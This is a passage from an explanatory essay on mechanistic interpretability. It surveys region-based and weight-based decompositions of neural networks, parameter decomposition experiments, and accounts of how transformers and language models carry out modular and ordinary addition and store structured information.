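In the last region, for example, the output is h1 − 2·h2 = s − 2·(s − 1) = 2 − s. The fourth pattern, with only h2 on, never occurs because s can't be above 1 and below 0 at once. The other exclusive-or network, which compares its inputs, has different regions. It has a boundary along the line x1 = x2, and its output is x1 − x2 on one side and x2 − x1 on the other.

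The inputs (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) all point in the same direction and differ only in strength, but the counting network's outputs are 0.5, 1 and 0. This is a problem for the view that networks compute with directions. If a direction had a fixed meaning and its strength were only a matter of degree, the output should not rise and then fall. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in an image classifier. Scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar changed the classifier's answer to "cheetah".

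Black and colleagues therefore proposed groups of neighbouring regions as the units of explanation. Two regions that share a side differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network usually treats inputs in them similarly. If the network uses regions to separate meanings, more boundaries should lie between the activations for pictures of different kinds of object than between those for pictures of the same kind. This was true in the trained classifier but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but grew in later layers.

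Other results were less favourable to regions. The researchers grouped texts by which neurons in GPT-2 were on or off, ignoring how active they were, and found groups with a clear theme, such as words for patients in medical trials. But the directions they found with an older method also mostly had a single meaning, so regions had no clear advantage. The researchers had also expected the classifier's answer to change where boundaries were dense. They found dense boundaries when they scaled activations down, but when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries.

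### Too many regions to list

The main difficulty is the number of regions. A hundred ReLU neurons in one layer can divide a plane of two inputs into at most 5,051 regions. With a hundred inputs or more, the maximum is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, far more than the number of examples in any training set. One layer that Black and colleagues studied takes 40,768 inputs. They label each region with a string of ones and zeros, one digit per neuron, so they can group similar regions without listing them all. But grouping similar strings doesn't show what the network does in those regions, and they acknowledge that regions don't yet provide features that people can understand one at a time.

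Regions also describe transformers less exactly. Many transformers use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their neurons have no sharp switching point, and attention is not linear even when every neuron's state is fixed. Within a single region of a ReLU network, the polytope lens and the directions view are identical, so regions add something only where activations cross boundaries that matter. Black and colleagues were "not sure" that the gains outweighed the drawbacks. They wrote that regions may offer little beyond what directions offer if networks mostly use linear representations.

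## Should we take apart the weights instead of the activations?

Directions, curves and regions all describe activations, which show what a network represents on a given input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its research on language model weights argues that activations are only the inputs and outputs of the network's computations, and that understanding the computations themselves requires studying the weights.

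A network's weights determine what it does on every input, including inputs nobody has tried, for which there are no recorded activations. But single weights are hard to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for very few of them in ordinary dense models, so researchers look for larger pieces of the weights to study.

### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

Attention heads are a good place to start because they have no neurons in the classical sense. In the basic design, one could rotate all of a head's queries and keys together without changing its behaviour, as with the residual stream, so a single number in a query has no fixed meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore described heads in 2021 by two products of matrices. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, then, leaving aside a scaling factor:

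```
score of position j, seen from position i  =  x_iᵀ · (W_Qᵀ · W_K) · x_j

what the head copies from position j       =  (W_O · W_V) · x_j
```

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce an attention head's queries, keys and values, and W_O writes the result back to the residual stream. The query–key matrix, W_Qᵀ·W_K, determines which positions the head attends to, and the output–value matrix, W_O·W_V, determines what it copies from them.

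As a made-up example, suppose one direction in the stream marks names and another marks pronouns. If the query–key matrix has a 4 in the row for pronouns and the column for names, and zeros elsewhere, a pronoun gives every earlier name a score of 4, but a name gives earlier pronouns a score of 0. The output–value matrix might then copy only the name's gender. Either matrix could change without affecting the other.

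Many newer models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. The product of the two matrices then becomes W_Qᵀ·R·W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. The same two tokens can therefore have a high score when they are adjacent and a low one when they are far apart.

These matrices describe a head's weights completely, but they are large. In a model whose stream has 768 dimensions, each matrix has 589,824 entries. A head may also do several jobs, and several heads may share a single job, so researchers need a way to divide the matrices further.

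### Layers without a nonlinear function

MLP layers are harder to analyse this way because a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices and prevents anyone from simply multiplying them together. One solution is to build networks without that function. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs:

h = (w·x) × (v·x)

This resembles the gated MLP layers in Llama 3, minus their nonlinear function. Because the layer only multiplies and adds, a table of numbers can show exactly how each pair of inputs affects the output. For example, a single bilinear unit computes exclusive-or if both of its weighted sums are x1 − x2:

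```
h = (x1 - x2) × (x1 - x2) = xᵀ · Q · x,     Q = [  1  -1 ]

[ -1   1 ]
```

Eigendecomposition, a standard calculation, splits Q into perpendicular directions and gives each one a strength. The direction (0.71, −0.71) has a strength of 2, and the direction (0.71, 0.71) has a strength of 0. We can therefore tell from the weights alone that the unit responds to the difference between its inputs and ignores their sum.

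*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) lists a 2024 study of bilinear layers by Pearce and others among the attempts to design models with interpretable weights. Pearce and colleagues found that a few directions often accounted for most of what an output responded to, both in image classifiers and in language models. They used the weights alone to construct images that fooled a classifier, detect overfitting and trace small circuits in a language model. The exact analysis requires bilinear layers, which most existing models don't have.

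### Pieces that read one direction and write another

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which have the form U·Vᵀ. Each of these takes the dot product of its input with V and multiplies U by the result, so its output always lies along U.

The first matrix in each exclusive-or network happens to be a single piece of this kind:

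```
counting network:    [ 1  1 ]  =  U·Vᵀ  with  V = (1, 1),   U = (1, 1)
                     [ 1  1 ]

comparing network:   [  1 -1 ]  =  U·Vᵀ  with  V = (1, -1),  U = (1, -1)
                     [ -1  1 ]
```

V is the sum of the inputs in the first network and their difference in the second, so the pieces show that the first network counts its inputs and the second compares them. In both networks, the piece writes to both neurons, so it doesn't correspond to either one alone.

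Most matrices can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways. For example, a matrix that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon can be split into just two pieces, but most inputs would need both. If it is split into five pieces, one for each feature, an input with a single active feature needs only one. A decomposition into more pieces can therefore be simpler to use on any one input.

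Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a training procedure called adversarial parameter decomposition. It aims to split a model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few pieces as possible needed on any one input.

### Which pieces can the network do without?

For every piece and every position in a text, a second network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay. An importance of 0 means that the researchers can remove it, or shrink it by any amount, without changing the model's output. To test a prediction, they multiply each piece by a number m:

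m = g + (1 − g)·r,  where r can be anything from 0 to 1

If g is 0.3, m can be anything from 0.3 to 1. The output should stay the same for every combination of m values across the pieces.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose two pieces push an output by +5 and −5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. The strict rule also excludes a decomposition with a separate piece for each training example, where all the other pieces count as unimportant. Such a decomposition would reproduce every answer without explaining any of them, but it would fail if some of the other pieces stayed on, because their contributions would add up to the wrong result.

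Nobody can test every combination, and random samples miss the worst cases. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant pieces each push an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Shrinking each piece by a random amount typically leaves an error of about 0.3, but removing all the pieces that push down leaves an error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for the values of r that cause the largest error.

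The training loss has five terms:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Keeps the model's output the same under the most damaging ablations the search can find |
| Random reconstruction | Keeps the output the same under random ablations, and stops training from stalling or caring only about the worst case |
| Importance | Makes as few pieces as possible important at each position |
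| Frequency | Breaks up pieces that do several unrelated jobs |
| Remainder | Makes the pieces add up to the original weights |

The frequency term is necessary because the importance term doesn't favor splitting two jobs that never occur together into separate pieces. One piece that is important at 1,000 positions gets the same importance penalty as two pieces that are important at 500 each. The frequency term multiplies each piece's count by the logarithm of one plus the count, so the penalty is 1,000·log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, for the single piece and about 8,970 in total for the two. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that any of these terms is the best choice.

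The network that predicts importance is itself a transformer. Based on its reported dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Even if the pieces are simple, the method depends on a large, opaque network to predict when each one matters.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the weight matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 into 38,912 pieces. Training left only 9,972 of them in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position.

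To see how much of the model the pieces capture, the researchers kept only some of them and measured how well the model predicted text. A lower loss means better predictions. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What they kept | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
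| All pieces, with the unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the right next token gets about a fifth less probability on average. Models learn most of what lowers the loss early in training, so this seemingly small increase means that the important pieces alone predict text only as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. The short description is missing most of what the model learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions, for which the figure was 10% of GPT-4's training, although it replaced only one layer. Such comparisons are loose because the figure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

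The test with damaging ablations went worse. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 means no change. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so a long search can make the model much worse than blind guessing by changing only pieces that are supposed not to matter.

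Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such search. Features in superposition interfere slightly with one another, and a search can make these small errors add up, as in the example with 100 pieces. They reduce this problem by making the search use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, which favours real defects over accidents of a single text. They still consider their result less robust than it should be, and they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough. Robustness matters because they mainly hope to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, which works only if the pieces needed for one input don't disturb the computation on another.

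### Are the pieces better than transcoder features?

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers, using the usual training for each method, the pieces raised the loss less than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. This held for all three ways they counted the parts. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because the pieces are trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to imitate one layer at a time.

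They therefore trained transcoders on the final output too, and the pieces lost their advantage. The best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the pieces. But those transcoders were trained on clean inputs from the original model. When each one instead received the slightly wrong output of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on these imperfect inputs did badly on clean ones. The pieces gave similar results in every setting, which suggests that they depend less on how they were trained.

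The pieces also showed no feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary produces ever narrower features. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose from half to four times the original number. The number of transcoder features in use, however, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Even when the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves can differ between runs. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each piece's vectors with the most similar ones from another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for the vectors that pieces write and 0.52 for those they read, where 1 means identical directions and untrained pieces score about 0.13. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61, although both fell to 0.44 or less when trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect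 that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a single piece is less a distinct component of the network than a result of one convenient way of dividing it.

### Jobs that several attention heads share

Attention is where the new units add most, because a piece of a query or key matrix can cover all the heads in a layer. In the model's second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are in use. The attention scores are sums over pairs of them:

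score = sum over all pairs of (what the query piece reads × how well the two pieces match × what the key piece reads)

There are only 720 such pairs, far fewer than the entries in one head's query–key matrix, and some have a recognisable function. One pair directs attention to the tokens just before the current one, and both of its pieces are important at nearly every position. Most models have a "previous token head" that does this, and one head in this layer does it more than the rest. But when the researchers removed that pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect on this behaviour.

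The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention back to these boundaries, over short distances in some heads and long ones in others.

A more selective example involves phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". One query piece responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. Two key pieces detect those words. A verb may mistakenly attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This behaviour occurs mostly in two heads, so heads would be reasonable units here, though they are poor units for the previous-token behaviour.

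### Six pieces or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They looked for the fewest pieces that could produce this answer with everything else turned off, and found six. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. On their own, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model.

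The small circuit is misleading. When a search could switch other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Apparently the six pieces promote the right word but don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. A search that accounted for damaging ablations kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues believe much earlier circuit research has the same problem, because it seldom tests circuits against damaging combinations. Drori's small circuits in sparse models also gave the right answers without matching the original model.

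The six pieces still matter. They closely match the two strongest paths in the larger circuit, and removing just one of them from the full model changed its answer to "his". For "The prince lost", the researchers found six other pieces, which made the model say "his" even after "princess". This suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something signals a woman. Not every piece has a single meaning. One of the pieces for "princess" responds to both female names and scientific text.

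Even the circuit of 150 pieces doesn't explain the computation. Its lines show roughly how strongly one piece affects another on one prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's answer from them. Taking the weights apart also doesn't eliminate neurons, because the pieces of an MLP layer's two matrices still interact through the layer's neurons, where the nonlinear function is applied. How the pieces combine there remains mostly unexplained.

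### Changing one piece by hand

If a piece has a clear function, editing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". In one of them, they replaced the vector U with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o", without further training. Changing what the model does after every colon would not have worked, because most colons aren't part of an emoticon.

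They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained change to a weight matrix. With only ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them, so the test shows that such edits are possible but doesn't show that they usually work.

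### Tying the pieces to features

Scaling the method to larger models is difficult. One way to save computing power is to decompose only part of a model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey recover only the pieces that process a chosen set of texts.

Cao and colleagues take another approach, published in September 2026. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which of many decompositions is right, and that activations can help to decide. Their method learns features and pieces together:

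1. An encoder turns the residual stream into a short list of active features, as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. Each feature switches one piece on or off.
3. Training requires the features to reconstruct the stream and the active pieces to reproduce the output of the weight matrix itself.

Because of the last step, the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the rest of the model. The researchers tested one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

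| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces tied to features | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as weight pieces | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, adversarial decomposition did about as well as guessing. Poor tuning may partly explain this. Cao and colleagues trained it themselves with the same loss settings for all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues say some of those settings need careful tuning for each new model. Ignoring pieces with low importance raised its score on GPT-2 to 0.53. But neither that change nor automatically adjusting one key setting brought it far above chance on the larger models, so tuning may not be the whole explanation.

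The new pieces also allowed more precise edits. In Qwen, removing pieces chosen to affect one feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for pieces from adversarial decomposition. The edits were still imprecise, since only about 5% of the total change fell on the intended feature.

The method gets these results without requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights, or the output to stay the same under every combination of ablations. When Cao and colleagues added versions of both requirements to the transcoder, most of its scores fell. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their own method. The pieces are therefore closer than those of Bushnaq and colleagues to a learned imitation of the matrix, and it becomes hard to distinguish taking apart weights from taking apart activations.

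As a further test, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for a circuit that other researchers had described in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the known circuit, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name. Cao and colleagues found pieces for each of these steps, and connections among them that fit the known order. When they removed one pair of query and key pieces from a head in the middle group, its attention to the repeated name fell sharply.

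The decomposition was trained without access to the known circuit, but the researchers knew which heads to examine, which made the result easier to obtain than a discovery from scratch. The pieces were also coarser than they had hoped. For example, one piece responds to any token that follows a name, whereas they had expected a piece for tokens that follow "John". They also only partly understand several other pieces that behave alike.

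## Can a trained network be described as an algorithm?

The circuit of 150 weight pieces for "The princess lost" shows which parts of a model matter for one answer, but a person couldn't work out the answer from it. They could with an algorithm, which is a list of steps that can be followed with pencil and paper. If a trained network carries out an algorithm, its neurons, directions and weights matter mainly as the places where the steps happen. One of the most complete descriptions of a network as an algorithm covers a very small transformer that adds two numbers.

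### Adding numbers by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

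Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Adding angles gives the same answer. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle of 2 o'clock.

The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle, and adding two cosines doesn't give the cosine of the sum. The right formulas multiply:

```
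cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B - sin A × sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

9 + 5:   cos = 0 × (-0.87) - (-1) × 0.5    = 0.5
         sin = (-1) × (-0.87) + 0 × 0.5    = 0.87      (the point at 60°)
```

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. When the sum is 2 on the 12-hour clock, an answer of 2 scores 1, an answer of 3 scores 0.87, and an answer of 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

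With 113 numbers on the circle, a single clock is too imprecise. The network uses five clocks that run at different speeds. Each step of 1 turns their hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. On the first clock, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because eight steps turn the hand 112/113 of the way around. But if all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores only 1.4.

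Nanda and colleagues found the clocks in the weights as well as in the activations. The matrix that maps neurons to output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five clocks. The neurons' activations along those directions closely follow the cosine and sine of the sum. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network perform much worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%, which suggests that what the clock description leaves out is mostly noise.

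The algorithm fits the neurons fairly well, since a formula with a single frequency describes 433 of the 512. But no neuron stands for a concept such as "large number". A typical neuron is active for evenly spaced values of its inputs, which would look arbitrary to someone who didn't know about the clocks. The meaning is in a sum, to which the neuron's activation contributes one term.

### The pizza algorithm

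Small changes to the network seemed to produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention in one of them so that it couldn't depend on the input. The clock algorithm requires multiplying one activation by another, which a transformer does most easily in its attention, so this network needed another method.

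Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and the point halfway between them lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7 o'clock. 12 and 2 also add up to 2, as do 11 and 3, and their halfway points lie in the direction of 1 o'clock. All three halfway points are on the straight line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The network only has to find the right pair of opposite slices, which takes an absolute value instead of a product. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

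This method has a characteristic weakness. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the signal shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

```
pizza score = |cos(half the angle between the inputs)| × clock score
```

The factor is 0.5 for 9 and 5, which are 120° apart, and 0 for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle alone gave the right answer for 33% of pairs and three gave it for 91%, so the network runs several imperfect copies of the method, and each handles some pairs that the others get wrong. The transformer with ordinary attention was always right with three circles, and its scores depended much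 less on the distance between the inputs.

The two networks now seem more alike than this. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of several designs and studied all the neurons of each frequency as a group. In networks with either kind of attention, the total input to such a neuron is roughly a wave in the first number plus the same wave in the second. A group of these neurons contains the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the pizza method. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

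The evidence for the clock was good, but much of it concerned what the network has computed by the end of its MLP layer, and both algorithms end with the angle of the sum, though they compute it differently. At a more general level, this difference disappears. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 11, for example, is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If the remainders are 2 and 1, the number must be 5. Similarly, each circle in the networks narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only one number fits all the circles.

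### Three accounts of how language models add

A chatbot isn't trained only to add, so its method of adding could be much less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of these layers are enough to produce the answer.

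Many of those neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and a third rule can single out one of them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

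The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, then tested these matches by removing neurons. On problems where a rule applied, removing all its neurons reduced accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined effect in favor of the right answer was weaker. The researchers had expected the model to fail where too few rules applied.

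Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and one from the Llama family. They describe addition as rotation. Each number from 0 to 99 has a position on a helix. The helix combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers' helix positions to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the position of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

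To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with a wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix position of the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for copying the complete activations. Using the nine directions that captured most of the variation raised it by only 6.1, although the helix also uses nine numbers. For multiplication by 1.5 and for whole-number division, the helix did worse than those nine directions, so the models probably store something else about numbers too. The account is also incomplete because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two positions into their sum. They say that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the small transformer either.

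The third account comes from the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate that narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers is enough, because only one of them ends in 5. The last digit comes from features that work like entries in a lookup table. One of these features is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

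### Do the three accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of units. On a circle that repeats every ten steps, each digit is 36°. The digit 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°, which add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, and 180° is 5. The table entry for 6 and 9 is therefore one case of the rotation. The rules of thumb translate in the same way:

| Rule of thumb | Position on a circle |
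|---|---|
| The sum is even | One of two points on the circle that repeats every 2 |
| The sum ends in 5 | 180° on the circle that repeats every 10 |
| The sum is between 80 and 99 | A stretch of the circle that repeats every 100 |

The accounts do predict different effects from damage. If the model has a separate entry for each pair of digits, removing one entry should affect only that pair. If it adds by rotation, damaging one circle should affect sums of every size.

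In a study of months and weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 neurons that do most of the adding fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The neurons in each group write to the circle with the same period. Each neuron adds an arrow along a fixed line, and its activation sets the arrow's length and which way it points along that line. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows on each circle add up to one that points to 22, which is at 72° on the circle with period 10. The neurons in a group together perform a rotation, although each one looks like a rule of thumb on its own. When the researchers removed only the two neurons that track odd and even, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

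The circles also explain why the sums that Feucht and colleagues copied from questions about months into addition problems sometimes came out 100 too high. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The account can also show where the model goes wrong. When the model got a question such as "twenty months after October" wrong, it had still computed the right sum (here, 30) in 63% of the tests, so it often failed only in turning the sum back into a month.

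Feucht and colleagues also come closer to explaining the missing step. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In questions about hours, days and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one number in one sum and the other number in the other, so they could supply the products that rotation needs. In plain addition, all of the neurons respond to mixtures of both numbers, and it is less clear how the model forms the answer. Other models may use a different method, since GPT-J's MLP layers have no such multiplication.

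*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes these findings as "an interacting plurality" of mechanisms. That seems a fair description of addition in language models, but it leaves open whether the mechanisms amount to a general rule. The method children learn, adding digit by digit and carrying, works for numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested for a general rule in a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. At first, the last digit of the sum was hard to find in the activations, although the last digits of both inputs were there. Even when the representation of the sum improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than the model had trained on. The failure may not be entirely in the adding, since the model may also have trouble representing longer inputs. Still, circles alone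 evidently don't give a model a procedure that extends to longer numbers.

### Storing what goes where

The order of the inputs doesn't matter when adding, but it does when subtracting, since 4 − 7 isn't 7 − 4. Most programs have to keep track of where each item belongs, which a plain sum of directions can't do.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. He treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, and gives each filler a role, such as first or second. The filler and the role each have a vector, and multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a small table, their tensor product. The tables for all the pairs are then added up. For example, let "house" be (1, 2) and "boat" be (3, 1), with (1, 1) for the first role and (1, −1) for the second:

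```
"house boat":   house × first    boat × second       sum

[ 1  1 ]    +    [ 3  -3 ]     =    [ 4  -2 ]
                [ 2  2 ]         [ 1  -1 ]          [ 3   1 ]

"boat house":   boat × first     house × second      sum

[ 3  3 ]    +    [ 1  -1 ]     =    [ 4   2 ]
                [ 1  1 ]         [ 2  -2 ]          [ 3  -1 ]
```

The two phrases have different tables, and we can recover either word of a phrase from its table. To find the first word of "house boat", multiply each row of its table by (1, 1), add up the results and divide by two. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is "house". Using (1, −1) instead gives (3, 1), which is "boat". A later layer can do this with weighted sums.

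Smolensky originally meant this as a way to design networks. In August 2026, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which he wrote with three colleagues, presented evidence that ordinary training also produces such structures. The paper allows one extra step, in which a matrix stretches, rotates and resizes the table to produce the network's own vector. That step preserves the structure but can hide it from anyone who examines one neuron at a time.

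Their method starts with a network whose vectors they want to explain, such as one that reverses a list of letters. They train a second model, which can use only fillers, roles and the final matrix, to reproduce those vectors as closely as possible. Then they replace the original vectors with the imitations and run the rest of the network. The output changed little, if at all, for several types of small network and for seven large language models. The researchers tested one of the large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, most thoroughly, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

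They could also edit the structure. After a network processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

Smolensky's scheme needs only 10,010 vectors to represent 10,000 words in ten roles. A network could instead have a separate direction for each combination, such as "scientist as subject", but that would take 100,000 directions. This saving doesn't prove that networks use the scheme. A test with new combinations is stronger evidence. The researchers trained an imitation on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still gave the right vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. A list of unrelated directions would have had no entry for that combination.

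The researchers choose the fillers and roles themselves, so even if their structure matches closely, another could fit equally well. The method also describes only how a network stores information at one point, not what the layers do with it. It supplies the data structures of a possible program, while the work on addition concerns the steps.

### Is training a search for programs?

Some interpretability researchers think that networks generally learn algorithms, and that this is why deep learning works. Their program-synthesis hypothesis is that training is in effect a search for simple programs that explain the data. They use "program" to mean a combination of simple steps that each depend on only a few inputs, as a logic gate does, so a lookup table for whole inputs wouldn't count.

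The model of ideal learning comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. An ideal learner would consider every program that could have produced the data and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another would get about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can do this in full. The hypothesis is that training gets similar results in some other way.

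The modular addition network is one of the best examples in its favour. It first memorised its training pairs and did badly on all others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400, and that accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers faded. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favoured rotation because it needs smaller weights than memorising. Networks trained without this or a similar penalty never made the switch. The example therefore shows a preference for a compact solution, but the researchers had built that preference into the training.

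Another argument starts from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others. An image classifier that did well on new photographs could also memorise a training set with random labels, from which it learned nothing useful. The size of a network therefore doesn't determine whether it generalises. According to the hypothesis, the difference arises because a fairly short program can tell cats from dogs, but no such program can reproduce random labels. Researchers have other explanations, for instance that training tends to settle on solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect performance.

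One objection to describing a trained network as an algorithm is that every network is already a program, since a computer runs it. Supporters answer that they mean the structure training adds. They compare a network to a programmable chip, whose grid of components stays the same whatever circuit an engineer configures on it. They also need to say what counts as finding an algorithm, because with enough freedom in matching its steps to activations, one could read an algorithm into almost any network.

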